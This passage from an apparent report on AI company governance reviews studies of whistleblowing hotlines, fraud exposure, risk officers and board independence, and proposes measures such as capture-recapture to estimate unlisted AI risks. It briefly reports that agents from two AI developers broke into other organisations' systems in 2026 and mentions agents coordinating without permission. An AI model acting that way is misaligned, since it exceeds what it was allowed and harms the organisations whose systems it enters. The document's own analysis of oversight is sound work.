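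Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes from an earlier version of their study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less money paid in settlements over the next three years. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one with heavier use than five-sixths of the others. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

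This is good evidence against executives' common fear that many reports mean many problems, but weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used theirs less. Honest managers might both encourage staff to speak up and do fewer things that get the company sued.

Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, adds that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Compliance officers suggested to him that people who report what happened to somebody else have often checked the story first, while those directly affected may have a grudge or be too frightened to report. Directors should therefore investigate second-hand warnings, such as those that made up much of Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman.

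However, managers decided which of these reports counted as substantiated. If an employee reported a danger that managers did not recognise, the managers would probably have closed the case as unfounded, and the study would have counted a true warning as a false one. This is a minor problem for reports of theft, but a serious one for measuring how well hotlines detect risks that management has not listed.

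In the Ethics Resource Center's (2010) survey of American workers, only three in 100 reports of misconduct went to a company hotline. Online forms have made reporting easier since then, but among the whistleblowers in ACFE's cases who went to a person instead of a formal channel, 32% told their direct supervisor first. Training supervisors to pass on odd observations might therefore bring a board more warnings than improving the hotline.

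Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested hotlines at nearly 250 companies by making four inquiries about alleged misconduct. At one-fifth of the companies he ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or directions to the wrong website. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through. Soltes could measure how quickly they answered, but not how well they would have investigated a real case.

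### Who reveals the frauds that companies miss

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at big American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to establish who first exposed it. Managers or directors revealed roughly a third, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues set these cases aside because frauds that a board stops early cause no public scandal and so would be missing from the count.

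Among the remaining 152 cases, employees revealed 17%, investors betting on a fall in the share price 14.5%, the media 13% and industry regulators 13%. Auditors revealed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. People who came across information in their ordinary work had an advantage over those who had to look for it.

Money seems to have mattered too. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15–30% of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey, only 15% of people who reported misconduct felt they had suffered retaliation. The gap is plausible, since most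 reports concern much smaller matters than frauds that reach the newspapers.

Auditors had little incentive to speak up. Half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client in the same year, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed it. After new rules in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they revealed rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues found no such change from a law passed in the same period to protect employees. Lawmakers who want AI auditors to look for unlisted dangers could draw on this result by making that search an explicit part of the job.

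Rewards may also draw people away from internal channels. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied lawsuits under the same reward scheme and found that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the regulator, and that internal reporting was less likely where governance was weak. The six named whistleblowers whose stories AIWI collected had all tried internal channels first, so they may not be typical.

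*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compares companies that faced whistleblower allegations with similar companies that did not. Misreporting fell at the accused companies for at least two years, although government attention may have caused some of the fall.

All of these studies begin with a fraud or an allegation that somebody noticed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds nobody notices. Its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Suppose that this scrutiny found fraud at nine in every 100 former clients, while ordinary checks found it at three in every 100 similar companies. If the two groups had been equally honest, ordinary checks were detecting

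3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.33

or a third of the frauds. These numbers are invented, but the actual estimate was also about a third, with a range from 29% to 52% depending on the kind of misconduct. The true share is lower if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds too. It is higher if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though the results held up when the researchers allowed for differences such as industry and region.

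### Risk officers and independent directors

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored the strength of risk management at about 70 large American banking groups. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with experience in finance. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. Between 1995 and 2010, high-scoring banks' shares also fell less on their worst days.

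Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power a bank's risk officer had, not just whether the bank had a risk officer. Pay is a useful indicator of power because outsiders can look it up and a bank is unlikely to pay a large salary to someone whose advice it ignores. But cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and lend carefully, in which case the officers are less responsible for the careful lending.

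Who the risk officer reports to may also matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. This supports having the head of safety at an AI company report directly to the board.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, however, found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that large American banks bought more of the new, complex derivatives after they appointed a chief risk officer. One of their explanations is that other managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for controlling risk. The two findings can both be true if powerful risk officers limit a bank's risk-taking while weak ones mainly reassure its managers. Engineers at an AI company could become careless in the same way if they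 assumed that a safety committee would catch their mistakes.

Independent directors are harder to study because companies choose their own boards. If a struggling company adds outsiders to reassure investors, a simple comparison will make the outsiders look harmful. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying changes that companies had not chosen. After Enron collapsed, new American rules forced some companies to add independent directors, while others already had enough.

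On average, adding outside directors made little difference to a company's performance. It helped at companies where information was easy to get and hurt at those where it was hard to get. To estimate how hard it was to get information about a company, Duchin and colleagues looked at how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts' profit forecasts disagreed and how wrong the forecasts were.

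Information about an AI developer's main risks is extremely hard for directors to get and understand. A new director can't learn from public accounts how agents behave during training, and may not understand the internal records either. If the finding applies to AI developers, a developer gains little from adding independent directors unless it also makes this information easier for them to get and understand, for example by giving them their own technical staff.

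*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covered 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards had worse share returns, partly because they raised more new capital, which protected lenders at the stockholders' expense. Share returns measure performance for stockholders, which can conflict with safety, so a director who delays a dangerous AI model could look like a failure on the same measure.

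Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Those directors may have understood the risks and accepted them because stockholders were profiting.

### How far this applies to unfamiliar dangers

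The results on fraud probably overstate how much a hotline would help with a new technical danger, because a hotline only helps if someone knows what to report. Fraud breaks a rule, and at least one person knows about it. A clerk who finds an invoice from a company that doesn't exist understands what it means and can look up whom to tell. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no rule to point to, and no colleague was hiding the answer from them.

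Bank risk officers also have better data. A bank has records of many thousands of defaulted loans, which its risk officer can use to estimate how many more will default in a recession. No AI developer has a comparable record of agents that coordinated without permission, so even a powerful executive may have no past cases to count. Banks' experience in 2008 is a closer parallel to AI than their ordinary lending is, because many of their models did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices.

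The findings about how people behave apply much more directly to AI companies, where employees also fear retaliation and tell their supervisors first. A company whose hotline is disconnected can miss a warning about a dangerous model as easily as a report of a false expense claim.

An average fall of 6.9% in lawsuits is valuable to an ordinary company, but it is very little evidence of whether a hotline would stop a once-in-a-decade failure that kills thousands of people. Settlements fell by more than lawsuits did, which might mean that early reports help most with expensive problems. But even the largest settlements in these studies involved far less harm than a catastrophe caused by AI would.

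### Grades for AI developers

The data outsiders have on AI companies consists mostly of grades. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The table compares the median with the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

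| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap between companies is largest in governance, so they could improve a good deal by copying one another. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Copying would not help much with finding dangers that aren't already listed, because even the best companies did very badly at it.

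The marks are only for written commitments, so a perfect score would not show that a company had found any risks. A developer could earn marks for promising an annual search for new dangers and keep them even if ten years of searches found nothing. The scoring also involves judgement, so another reader might have given somewhat different marks.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The index uses companies' policies, their answers to a questionnaire and results from published safety tests of their models. The test results are useful because they depend on how a model behaves. But the tests cover harms that somebody has already defined, and no indicator measures how many dangers a company discovered itself or how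 quickly its directors heard about them.

In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades, broke into other organisations' systems. This doesn't prove the grades were wrong. Both companies build some of the most capable agents and disclosed what happened, while a company with a lower grade might have had a similar incident without noticing.

Researchers also have little hope of testing the grades statistically. With only 12 companies, the correlation between scores and incidents would have to exceed about 0.58 (1 is a perfect match) to rule out chance at the usual standard. Few measures of governance predict anything that well. Stubben and Welch could detect much smaller effects because they had more than 1,000 companies.

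### Why raw counts mislead

The numbers that directors can most easily collect from their own company are often misleading. Suppose one developer has 20 unrecognised dangers and its staff report a quarter of them, while another has ten and its staff report 80%. The first board receives five reports and the second receives eight, so the second company looks worse. But it has half as many dangers, and only two are unreported, compared with 15 at the first.

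Counting actions has similar problems. OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested two delays, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many dangerous releases it reviewed.

ACFE's survey contains a good example of a misleading comparison. ACFE states that employees whose organisations offered fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. Its evidence is that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for this gives

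(0.71 ÷ 0.67) ÷ (0.29 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 1.2

Trained employees were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to submit a tip, whereas the published comparison implies that they were more than twice as likely. Training may still be worthwhile, but a board that relied on that comparison would greatly overestimate the effect of training.

### What directors could measure

The time from the first sign of a danger to its escalation would be more informative. At OpenAI in 2026, nearly four-fifths of the delay in stopping the agents came after staff had first seen the problem. To measure this time, a company has to include warnings that have not reached the directors. If six out of ten warnings reached them within two days and the other four were still with a manager after 60 days, the average for the six would look excellent. Reporting that 60% arrived within a week and four were still outstanding would be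 more honest.

Measuring the delay also requires searching old records for the first sign of a problem, because counting from when a manager opens a case leaves out the weeks before. To limit hindsight bias, the search should cover a random selection of incidents as well as disasters.

Directors could also track the share of incidents that outsiders, such as customers, journalists or victims, found first. These are the incidents that the company's own checks missed or were slower to find. The company would need a firm rule about who counts as first. Dyck and colleagues credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the media usually call the whistleblower. A company can also lower this share by giving outsiders less access, so the board should look at it alongside how many outsiders are able to check.

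Soltes's method would work well inside an AI developer. An auditor could submit ten realistic but harmless test reports over a year, through supervisors as well as the hotline, and count how many reached the safety committee. If only four did, the directors would know the company was losing most warnings. Staff would need to know that these tests happen, and the auditor would have to stop each one before it disrupted real work.

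The Andersen study suggests another check. A company could choose 5% of its training runs at random and have people examine them thoroughly. If the reviewers found problems in eight runs out of 100 and ordinary monitoring found them in only two, the monitoring would be catching about a quarter of the runs with problems. This takes a lot of skilled time, but it can detect problems that no automated alert has flagged.

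None of these figures shows how many dangers nobody has listed. One way to try to estimate that number is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it.

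Suppose that two teams review an AI model independently. The first finds 12 risks, the second finds ten, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about a third of the risks that exist. If its ten risks are a third of the total, the total is

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together, the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different risks, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither has seen. Unlike a list of known risks, this estimate gives directors a reason to keep looking and a rough idea of how many remain to be found.

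The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had five risks in common, the estimated total would have been 24, and if they had three, it would have been 40. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded entries describe the same risk, and missed matches will make the overlap look too small and the estimate too high. Dividing the work to avoid duplication will also reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

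The more serious error goes the other way, because the method assumes that a risk one team misses is no harder for the other team to find. In practice, some risks are obvious and others are obscure. Imagine a model with ten obvious risks, each of which either team has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, for which the chance is 10%. On average, each team finds

0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 12 risks

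and the number on both lists is

0.8 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 6.8

The estimated total is then 12 × 12 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 21, although there are really 50 risks. The teams have found about 17 different risks, so they appear to have missed only four, when they have missed about 33. The estimate is too low because both teams find the obvious risks, which increases the overlap between their findings and so lowers the estimate.

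If both teams work only from management's list of dangers, neither can find an unlisted risk, and the estimate will be the same whether there are 20 such risks or 200. Directors should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum and choose reviewers who work in different ways. One team might run the company's tests while the other reads user complaints and talks to support staff. If the two teams found no risks in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no total, but the directors would have good reason to order a third review.
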